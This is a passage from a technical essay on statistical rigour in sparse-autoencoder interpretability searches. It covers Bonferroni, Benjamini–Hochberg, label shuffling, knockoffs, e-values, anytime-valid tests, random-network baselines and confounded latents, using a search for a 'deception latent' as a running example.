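Independence is unrealistic for latents, but Wang also proves that the FDR stays below α under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that when one unrelated latent scores well by luck, the others become more likely to score well too. Duplicate latents in a one-sided test fit this description, but latents that compete with one another may not. In a TopK dictionary, for example, a latent can only become active on a token by displacing another.

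For arbitrary dependence, the FDR of Benjamini–Hochberg can be higher than α by a factor of up to

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1M \approx \ln M + 0.58$$

When tests are dependent, the false discovery rate under Benjamini–Hochberg can exceed its nominal level by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of latents tested. This factor is 10.3 for 16,384 latents and 17.9 for 34 million, so a nominal 5% rate could in principle be 51% or 90%. Benjamini–Yekutieli removes this risk by dividing every threshold by the factor. The correction is so strict that, with 16,384 latents, its cutoff is more lenient than Bonferroni's only if at least 11 latents pass.

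The factor describes the worst possible arrangement, and a real dictionary is unlikely to come close to it. But duplicate latents produce chance matches in batches, so an FDR of 5% could mean a few false discoveries in every search, or none in most searches and hundreds in a few. A researcher who runs only one search can't tell whether it produced none, a few or hundreds.

### Shuffling the labels

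Instead of guarding against every possible dependence, a researcher can measure how high the best chance match gets in the actual data. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed the standard method:

1. Score every latent with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the prompts, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Score every latent again and record only the highest score.
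4. Repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
5. Accept the latents whose true scores exceed about 95% of the recorded maxima.

Shuffling breaks any link between activations and labels, so each recorded maximum is the best match in a search with nothing to find. If a latent beats all 999 maxima, its p-value, already corrected for the whole dictionary, is 1 in 1,000. The method controls the family-wise error rate provided that, without a real association, any assignment of the labels to the prompts would have been equally likely. (It also requires that a real association in some latents leave the joint behaviour of the unrelated ones unchanged.)

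This method suits latents well because each shuffle keeps a prompt's activations together, so duplicates stay duplicates and sparse latents stay sparse. The researcher does not need to assume a bell curve or estimate the effective number of tests. The method also does not require p-values near one in a billion, which would take around a billion shuffles per latent to estimate. A thousand shuffles are enough to locate the 95th percentile of the maximum. Each shuffle involves only the nonzero entries, at most 600,000 for the fifty prompts used earlier, so the calculation can run on a laptop.

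The main risk is shuffling labels between units that aren't independent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got too low a benchmark because they shuffled labels between individual answers. When prompts come from templates, all prompts from the same template must change labels together. Four templates, two deceptive and two honest, allow only six assignments, so no latent could have a p-value below 0.17. Ten templates, split evenly, allow 252.

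Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, estimated the distribution of the maximum with a bootstrap instead of shuffling. The bootstrap imitates sampling noise by giving each text's deviation from the average a random weight. The data came from an economics experiment in which 1,033 people explained why someone else had joined a campaign to oppose defunding the police. Some were told that the person joined after reading an article, and others that the person joined before reading it. Carlson recorded which of 12,005 latents from a Gemma 2 dictionary were active anywhere in each answer and compared the two groups.

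Two latents passed at a family-wise error rate of 5%, both related to articles. Bonferroni would have accepted the same two, because its cutoff is a *t*-statistic of about 4.6 and theirs were 5.0 and 4.8. The next highest was 4.3. So allowing for the dependence between latents did not add any discoveries in this search.

Carlson then relaxed the criterion, so that a search counted as a failure only if it made five or more false discoveries. The cutoff came from the fifth-highest score in each bootstrap sample, and 11 latents passed. One was more active on words of uncertainty such as "might" in the group that had not been told about the article first. Up to four of the 11 could be false without the search counting as a failure. The guarantee is also only approximate, and it requires large samples and a small permitted number of errors. Most of the 11 labels mention articles or the defunding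 debate, so the latents are probably not 11 separate findings.

Carlson proves that the procedure will almost certainly detect effects much larger than √(ln M / n), up to a constant that depends on the data. The threshold in this guarantee depends on M only through its logarithm, as it does with Bonferroni.

### Model-X knockoffs

The procedures so far test each latent separately, so a latent can pass just because it is often active alongside another that tracks the behaviour. Knockoffs test the narrower hypothesis that a latent carries no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide.

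For every latent, the researcher generates an artificial copy, or *knockoff*. Swapping any latent with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and copies unchanged. The researcher creates the copies without using the labels, so a copy cannot add any information about the behaviour. The researcher then trains a classifier on both sets to predict the label. Each latent's score, W, is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight.

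For an unrelated latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive, since the original and the copy are interchangeable. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many unrelated latents have strongly positive ones. For a target FDR of q, the version called knockoff+ accepts all latents with W of at least τ, where τ is the smallest value of t that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W \ge t} \le q$$

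This controls the FDR for any dependence between latents, but only if the copies have the right distribution.

Enkhbayar was the first to apply the method to sparse autoencoders, in the search for sentiment latents mentioned earlier. The search used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews marked positive or negative. For the 512 latents that remained after filtering, Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell-curve model of the activations and aimed for an FDR of 10%. The procedure selected 129 latents, and Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

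The second half of that conclusion does not follow, because controlling the FDR limits how many unrelated latents get onto the list, but not how many related ones are left off. A latent may also be left off because another latent carries the same information. If two latents are always active together, neither adds information beyond the other, so knockoffs can leave both off the list even when each tracks sentiment perfectly.

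Near-duplicates also weaken the test for all the other latents. Enkhbayar's method uses a single number, *s*, to set how much every copy may differ from its original, and the most redundant combination of latents limits *s*. With an exact duplicate in the set, *s* would fall to 0.004 (or to zero without a small adjustment to the calculation). A latent with a variance of 1 would then have a correlation of 0.996 with its copy, and the classifier could hardly distinguish the two.

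The bell-curve model fits sparse activations poorly. For example, the latent with the third-highest score was active on 5.2% of the sentences (about 213) and zero on the rest. Its bell-curve copy has a different nonzero value on every sentence, and many of those values are negative. The original and the copy are not interchangeable, so the guarantee does not strictly apply, and the true FDR could be above or below 10%.

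That latent ranked third despite being active on only one sentence in twenty, so some of the rarer latents among the 98.4% that Enkhbayar filtered out may also be informative.

Two other pieces of evidence in the paper are weaker than they look. Enkhbayar reports that the selected latents have much higher W than the rest (Cohen's *d* = 1.79) and takes this as a sign that the method found real signal. But the latents were selected for high W. Even if W were random draws from a normal distribution, the top quarter would differ from the rest by a *d* of about 2.7. Enkhbayar also describes latents with strongly negative W as misleading patterns that a simple correlation would have wrongly accepted. But unrelated latents should get negative scores about half the time, and the procedure uses those scores to set its threshold.

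The remaining shortlist of 129 latents is probably much richer in sentiment information than one chosen without any correction. Repeating the analysis with copies that are zero as often as the originals would show how much of the list depends on the bell-curve model.

### E-values and e-BH

An *e-value* is an alternative to the p-value. It is never negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. In that case the bet makes no money on average, so the probability of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

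*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced e-BH, a counterpart to Benjamini–Hochberg. The researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least M/(αk), and accepts the top k latents. This keeps the FDR at or below α however the latents depend on one another, without a logarithmic correction factor.

To prove this, suppose the procedure accepts R latents. Each false discovery then adds 1/R to the false share. Every accepted latent has an e-value of at least M/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/M times its e-value. The false share is therefore at most α/M times the sum of the e-values of all the unrelated latents. There are at most M of these e-values and each averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most α. As with the expected number of false positives, this holds however the latents depend on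 one another.

E-values also let researchers choose which latents to report, under a rule that has no equivalent for p-values. As *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points out, a researcher may report any set of S latents, chosen for any reason, as long as each has an e-value of at least M/(αS). To report only ten latents with labels about lying, out of 16,384, a researcher using α = 0.05 needs an e-value of at least 32,768 for each.

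The drawback is a loss of power, especially when the e-values come from p-values. One valid conversion is e = 1/√p − 1. In the ten-latent example, it turns the smallest p-value, 0.0001, into an e-value of 99, but a single discovery would require 200. None of the ten latents passes. Wang and Ramdas recommend e-values mainly where they arise naturally or where a valid p-value is hard to obtain, such as in experiments that continue until the evidence is strong enough.

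### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

Suppose a researcher removes a latent from the model's activations on one prompt after another, checks the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts, and plans to stop once they look convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. With repeated checks, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value rises above 5%.

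*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this problem for experiments that intervene on a model's internal activity. It replaces the single interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average. The researcher can then check the results after every prompt and stop at any time, which is what *anytime-valid* means.

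The simplest version divides the 5% error probability among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of 6/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after 2,000 prompts is the average plus or minus 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval that is valid only if the results are checked once.

A second version uses betting and gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the true average, the researcher starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(B − m) after each score B. The stake λ can depend on earlier scores but not on the current one. If m is the true average, the capital does not grow on average, so the researcher rules out any m for which the capital reaches 20.

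Asiaee tried both on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The experiment copied the activity of a group of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from a normal prompt into a corrupted one and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. A group of 13 heads restored 97% of the normal behaviour on average. The betting version needed 102 prompts to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

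Someone who tests many components this way still has to correct for their number. Asiaee suggests dividing the error probability by the number of components or using e-BH. With the first option, the number of prompts needed again grows logarithmically with the number of components. For a one-look interval of plus or minus 0.1, Asiaee's formula gives 185 prompts when testing one component and about 1,050 when testing 34 million.

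*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) combines sequential betting with e-BH to test latents. For each candidate, Khera compares the model's behaviour with and without the latent and accumulates the evidence in an *e-process*, a running betting capital that is a valid e-value whenever the researcher stops.

In a simplified version of such a bet, the null hypothesis is that removing a latent makes the model's answer worse on no more than half of prompts. The researcher multiplies the capital by 1.5 each time the answer gets worse and by 0.5 each time it does not. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is at most 1. With 89 candidates and an FDR of 5%, a latent needs a capital of 1,780 to pass if no other latent does. If removing it makes the answer worse on 80% of prompts, the capital typically reaches this level after about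 40 prompts. With 34 million candidates, reaching the required capital would take about 110 prompts.

On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Khera's procedure accepted six of 89 candidates at an FDR of 5%. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with a Gaussian model accepted none of the 89. On a synthetic task with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it found latents with large effects more often than those with small ones.

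The comparison with knockoffs is weaker evidence than the counts of six and zero suggest. The two methods test different hypotheses. Removing a latent can harm the model's answers even if other latents carry the same information about the label. Also, knockoff+ at an FDR of 5% must accept at least 20 latents or none, because of the 1 in its numerator. If Khera used that version at that level, it could not have returned a list of six. The result is still a useful warning about running knockoffs on a short list of candidates, few of which are likely to matter.

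Khera's guarantee covers only the 89 candidates, not the dictionary they came from. It also requires valid bets, so the prompts used to choose the candidates cannot be reused to test them unless the bets account for that choice.

### What the guarantees cover

Each procedure controls false rejections of a particular null hypothesis. For Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and label shuffling, the null is usually that a latent's activation has the same distribution in both groups of prompts. For knockoffs, the null is that the latent adds no information about a prompt's label beyond what the other latents provide. For Khera's tests, the null is that the model does not need the latent for the task. None of these hypotheses is about what the latent represents, so rejecting them does not confirm an interpretation of the latent.

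Rejecting one of these hypotheses also doesn't tell us whether to reject the others. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two internal variables are always equal, but the model's output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect.

Guo and colleagues found similar gaps in real models after using Benjamini–Hochberg to select latents. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked of 39 selected latents barely changed this, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their main results, but it is consistent with their broader findings. Across four models, linear predictions based on a latent's association with the output gave the correct direction for the effect of removing that latent in only 17% to 35%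 of cases, counting predictions of no effect as wrong.

The strongest result in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's search was a latent labelled as responding to cryptographic keys. It had a Cohen's *d* of 2.93 and easily passed Holm's correction. It was active on 42 of GPT-2 small's 61 failures and 3 of its 239 successes. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about handing over "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. Removing the latent did not help the model, which then answered two of the "keys" prompts correctly instead of three.

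When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left those prompts out, only five latents passed instead of 146, though some of the drop must be due to having fewer failures to compare. They also repeated the search on four new sets of prompts. The model kept failing on "the keys", but the top latent was never the one from the original search. Holm's procedure had worked correctly, since the original latent's association with the failures was far too strong to be luck, but that latent was responding to the word "keys".

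## What the same analysis finds in random networks and random dictionaries

Correction procedures calculate how often chance would produce a result. A more direct check is to run the same analysis on a *null baseline*, a system that cannot contain what the researcher is looking for. If a network with random weights yields a "deception latent" as convincing as the one from a trained model, the trained model's latent is poor evidence that the model learned anything about deception.

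### The dead salmon

The best-known null baseline is a brain scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. For each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a difference at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

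Chance alone should produce about eight false positives. Finding sixteen is unsurprising because neighbouring voxels share noise and the analysis smoothed the images, so false positives cluster, much as they do with duplicate latents. When Bennett and colleagues controlled the FDR or the family-wise error rate, no voxel passed, even when they allowed a rate of 25%.

Correction for multiple comparisons was common at the time but far from universal. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had. Many of the rest used a stricter threshold and ignored small clusters, which is no substitute for correction. In simulations that Bennett and colleagues cite, pure noise almost always produced a cluster of at least 10 voxels at p < 0.005.

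The salmon study supports a narrower conclusion than the one people often cite it for, that brain scans are unreliable. *Go Figure*, a paper about images in neuroscience, attributes this misreading partly to the study's only figure, which shows the voxels that passed before correction and not the empty result afterwards. The salmon's brain could not respond to the photographs, so the scanner recorded only noise, and a correction for noise removed everything. A random neural network, by contrast, does respond to its input, and in the same way every time.

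### A language model with random weights

This difference appears in the untrained BERT model from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A multiple-comparisons correction would probably remove the model's weak correlations with the sentiment of film reviews. But a probe trained on its activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences left out of the probe's training, which luck in the choice of sentences cannot easily explain.

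This is probably because a random network still carries information about words. It turns "dull" into the same random vector wherever the word appears, and some trace of that vector survives the later layers and the averaging over the sentence. A probe can learn to associate this trace with bad reviews, so it can predict sentiment from the network's activations even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

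*The Dead Salmons* therefore proposes comparing a trained model with many randomised copies of itself instead of with random guessing. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. In a search, the score to compare is the top-ranked latent's score in each network, so that the search covers as many latents in each random network as in the trained one.

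The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third probe, on the small language model Pythia-160M, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any processing). The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly, so the final trained layers scored far above the random copies.

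A trained model that ties with a random network may still represent the concept. The task can't show whether it does, because the words alone are enough to predict the answer. The trained BERT may well represent sentiment in a way that accounts for negation or irony, but a probe on averaged activations can score well without such a representation.

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples from a search for deception are additions.

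| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the data, random seed or settings, or lacks a correction | The top latent matched these 50 prompts by luck |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | The model represents deception, but no single latent tracks it |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different sets of latents account for the same lies |
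| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | A latent predicts the label, and the researcher concludes that the model uses it to deceive |

The BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Multiple-testing corrections address part of the estimation error, and comparisons with random networks reveal much of the mismatch. Neither method helps much with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deeper problem.

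It gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches off B, A alone still reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, but so does B alone, and so do the two together. More data of this kind will never show whether only A matters, only B matters, or both do. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the possibility that only B matters. The same test on B rules out the possibility that only A matters.

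The paper exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. A search through a dictionary qualifies as long as it produces a shortlist, but not once the researcher presents the top latent as a finding.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A probe uses labels, so perhaps it is no surprise that it finds something to use. Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, and researchers often take the readability of their latents as a sign that they have found the model's own concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each model:

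- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings
- the original model before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether those tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. So it is possible to fail the test, but a network only has to treat the same word consistently to pass.

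Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. Language may already have a sparse structure, with few of its many words and topics present at any one point, and random layers may preserve it. If an activation vector is **x** = D**z**, where **z** is mostly zeros and the columns of D are directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives W**x** = (WD)**z**. The directions change but **z** stays the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. Random layers may also make activations sparser than they were. In toy experiments, even structureless noise became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a small random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in a language model.

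Latents in the trained and random models get similar scores but differ in what they respond to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has zero entropy. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while in the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise. A latent that responds to one word is about the easiest kind to describe, so a dictionary full of them can get an excellent average score. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, however, since the noise control had it too.

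Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2023 and drawn a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone would. This conclusion rests on their own reading of the latents, though they published them all for others to check. It fits the later scores from Heap and colleagues, who found a wider gap between trained and random versions in the smaller Pythia models.

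Bricken and colleagues made another argument, which the results from random networks do not undermine. An autoencoder learns from activations at one point in the model, without information about how the rest of the model uses them. If a latent is active on Arabic script and also makes the model more likely to write Arabic script, the match must come from the model. A random network has not been trained to use its latents, so such a match would occur only by accident.

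Another possible signal is whether a second autoencoder finds the same latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that automatic descriptions of latents scored high in both a trained and a random GPT-2, but the random model's latents did not recur when the autoencoder was trained from a different random seed. Recurrence therefore counts in a latent's favour. Failure to recur is harder to interpret because many latents in trained models don't recur either.

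None of these studies measured the results of a search. An average over 100 randomly chosen latents describes the typical latent, while a search returns the most extreme one. Suppose 5% of a trained model's latents track abstract concepts and the rest track single words. A sample of 100 would contain about five abstract ones, too few to move the average much, but a search for deception might well rank one of them first. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores do not show autoencoders learning anything extra from trained models, not that they learn nothing extra.

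### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted versions. In the *frozen decoder* version, each latent's direction stayed at its random starting value. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, the direction could move, but its cosine similarity to the starting value had to stay at or above 0.8. In the *frozen encoder* version, the weights that determine what activates a latent stayed random, and training adjusted only the thresholds and directions.

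In the headline results, the best restricted version on each measure scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. The corresponding scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for a probe that uses a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test changes latents to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without also changing its output that Parisians speak French.

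No single restricted version achieved all of these. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, at the middle layer.

| Version | Variance explained | Single-latent probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to the score for no effect. At a later layer, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test cannot distinguish them there.

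The soft-frozen decoder matches full training on editing, but it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any latent's permitted range including a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out reaching the direction, but a latent can still move towards it. A latent that starts at right angles to a concept can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and reach 0.6 with the concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the highest cosine such a latent can reach with the concept to 0.31, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

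The frozen encoder is the most relevant version for a search, because researchers rank latents by when they are active, and the encoder determines that. A frozen decoder comes with a fully trained encoder, so its latents can still learn to detect things. The frozen encoder scored 0.64 on the single-latent probe, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.72 for full training. About 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. So random directions produce some respectable matches, though not as good as those from training.

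Korznikov and colleagues conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, because among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with a concept by chance. Unlike a match due to sampling luck, a random direction that happens to lie near a concept's direction will keep matching on new prompts, so testing on new data won't rule it out. The correlation formula from the earlier section also applies to directions, and it implies that the best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.1 with any given concept. Close matches are easier to get than this suggests, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

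The claim that the restricted versions "match" full training is also too strong. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons on each measure, with three random seeds per version. Full training was significantly better in 21 of the 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of the 30 for editing. Three seeds are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the suite that supplied several of these tests and found its measures noisier and less able to tell autoencoders apart than researchers had assumed. Even the best measure, a form of sparse probing, struggled to separate variants of the same design. A small gap on such a test may therefore reflect the test's limits more than any similarity between the dictionaries.

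Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem because the true directions are known. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time, then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. However, three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common ones.

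When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none, so the task was possible, but reconstructing the activations well did not guarantee success. The artificial data left out the correlations between concepts found in real text, and TopK showed no comparable advantage on Gemma. Still, the result suggests that a dictionary may lack latents for rare concepts. If deception is uncommon in the autoencoder's training text, for example, the dictionary may have no latent for it, and a search will still return the highest-ranked of the other latents.

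### Choosing a null baseline

Each baseline destroys one thing and keeps the rest, so each answers a different question.

| Null baseline | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Model, dictionary and activations | Could the best match be luck in this set of prompts? |
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and prompts | Does the match depend on anything the model learned? |
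| Random weights with trained embeddings | The above, plus the model's word vectors | Does it depend on anything learned beyond the word vectors? |
| Random directions | Model and activations | Does it depend on the directions the autoencoder learned? |
| Activity-matched latents | Model and dictionary | Does this latent matter more than others that are equally active? |

Suppose a researcher searches 16,384 latents on 50 prompts and finds one that separates deceptive from honest prompts with a Cohen's *d* of 2.6. With shuffled labels, the best latent rarely exceeds 1.7, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The researcher then randomises the model's weights, trains a new autoencoder on its activations and repeats the search, and the best latent reaches 2.4. Since a random network's activations carry little information beyond which words are present, the deceptive prompts probably differ from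 the honest ones in vocabulary. When the researcher rewrites the prompts to use the same words in both groups, the random network's best latent falls to 1.5, while the trained model's is still 2.5.

The latent depends on something the model learned, though not necessarily on deception. A trained model can also recognise sales talk, nervousness or fiction, and a random network can't separate any of these from the words themselves.

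Random directions are not naturally sparse. About half of them activate positively on any given token, so an unadjusted random dictionary would be far more active than a trained one. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, therefore kept only the 24 largest activations per token in both dictionaries. In one task, its regression selected 107 trained latents but 408 random directions, so the study compared the 107 latents with the 107 random directions that had the largest weights.

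A random dictionary with the same average activity as the trained one may still not be a fair comparison. The one in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matched the trained dictionary's average of about 128 active latents, but its median was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in a sample of text. Some of the trained dictionary's advantage could come from its more even activity. The paper did set its rule for interpreting the comparison in advance. It would keep its title if the trained dictionary was significantly better on at least 12 of 16 tests, and describe its contribution more modestly if the random one scored within noise of it on at least 8.

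A baseline must also be able to change the result. *The Dead Salmons* suggests applying one random rotation to all of a layer's activations, which takes little compute. Rotating the activations before the encoder makes every latent point in a new direction relative to the model, while the angles between latents stay the same. But the rotation makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe trained afresh on the rotated activations, because training can rotate the probe's weights to match.

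Computing time may limit how many baselines a researcher can run. Shuffling labels takes little compute, but random weights require training a new autoencoder for every random network. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, training autoencoders for the 20 random networks needed for a p-value below 0.05 would take 240 hours.

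## Real associations that do not support the claimed role

Multiple-comparison corrections and shuffled-label controls only address matches that arise by chance. They don't detect confounded matches, in which the association is real but something other than the claimed role explains it. One example is the latent in GPT-2 small that responded to the word "keys".

### More prompts make a confound more significant

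Collecting more data is the usual remedy for chance matches, but it makes confounded matches look more convincing. Suppose the word "secret" appears in 30% of deceptive prompts and 10% of honest ones, and one latent is active, always at the same strength, only on prompts that contain the word. As the researcher collects more prompts, this latent's correlation with deception stays at about 0.25, while the highest correlation expected by chance falls.

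| Prompts | Correlation of the "secret" latent | Best chance correlation among 16,384 latents | Typical p-value of the "secret" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.0004 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Fifty prompts are too few to distinguish the latent from those that match by chance. With 500, its p-value is well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000031, which few if any unrelated latents will pass.

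The same thing happens to latents with a much weaker link to the behaviour. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, studied searches for treatment effects in randomised trials where the data are images or video and nobody has specified in advance what the treatment might change. They prove that as the sample size n grows, the probability approaches 1 that a Bonferroni-corrected search accepts every latent with a real difference between the groups above some fixed minimum size. A latent's test statistic grows with √n, while Bonferroni's cutoff depends only on the number of latents M, roughly as √(2 ln M), so the statistic eventually exceeds the cutoff. The same happens at a fixed sample size if the treatment's effect gets stronger.

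In one illustration, one latent measures the affected outcome exactly and many others pick up 1% of it. If the treatment shifts the outcome by one standard deviation, each of the others has a Cohen's *d* of about 0.01. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, an 80% chance of detecting any given one of them requires about 1.2 million observations. If the treatment's effect is ten times as strong, about 12,000 are enough. Each of these detections is a true discovery, but the researcher gets a list of thousands of latents for a single effect.

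### Removing redundant latents one at a time

Mencattini and colleagues propose a procedure called Neural Effect Search, which works as follows:

1. Test every latent for a difference between the treated and untreated groups, with Bonferroni's correction.
2. Of the latents that pass, keep the one with the largest effect.
3. Test the remaining latents again, this time comparing treated and untreated cases that have similar activations of the latent already kept.
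4. Repeat until no latent passes.

Suppose a treatment makes ants groom each other more. Latent A is active on grooming, and latent B responds mainly to shadows but slightly to grooming. At first, both differ between clips of treated and untreated ants. Among clips with the same activation of A, B should no longer differ between the groups, so the procedure drops it. A latent for a separate effect, such as ants walking faster, would still differ, so the procedure would keep it in the next round.

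Mencattini and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the procedure returns exactly one latent per effect. Their strongest assumption, by their own account, is that the autoencoder has nearly separated the effects, so that each effect has a latent that mainly represents it. The proof also assumes a limit on the bias from comparing cases by something the treatment has already changed.

The researchers tested Neural Effect Search on simulated trials built from photographs of faces, using attributes such as hats and glasses. As the sample or the effect grew, every method found the true effects, but the standard corrections also accepted more and more redundant latents. Neural Effect Search mostly avoided this. When the researchers specified that there were two effects to find, the standard methods found the stronger one and then usually chose another latent that partly tracked it, missing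 the weaker effect. A shortlist of the top ten latents can have the same problem and contain ten versions of the most obvious difference.

The real trial used 44 videos of ants and a dictionary of 4,608 latents, of which the procedure returned two. One was active during grooming and predicted it better than any other latent. The other responded to a black mark in the background that appeared only in some early batches of recordings. All the videos with the mark happened to have the same treatment. More footage from those batches would have made the second latent more statistically significant, but a new trial with a new random assignment would probably have removed the association.

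Mencattini and colleagues count the second latent as a success because the difference was real and an expert could see at a glance that it was irrelevant. That is reasonable for a black mark on a dish, but few confounds in text are as easy to see. The researchers also did not apply the Bonferroni correction because their sample was so small. At a threshold of 0.05, up to about 230 of 4,608 unrelated latents would pass a single round by chance. The grooming result is therefore convincing mainly because earlier studies with hand-labelled video had already found it.

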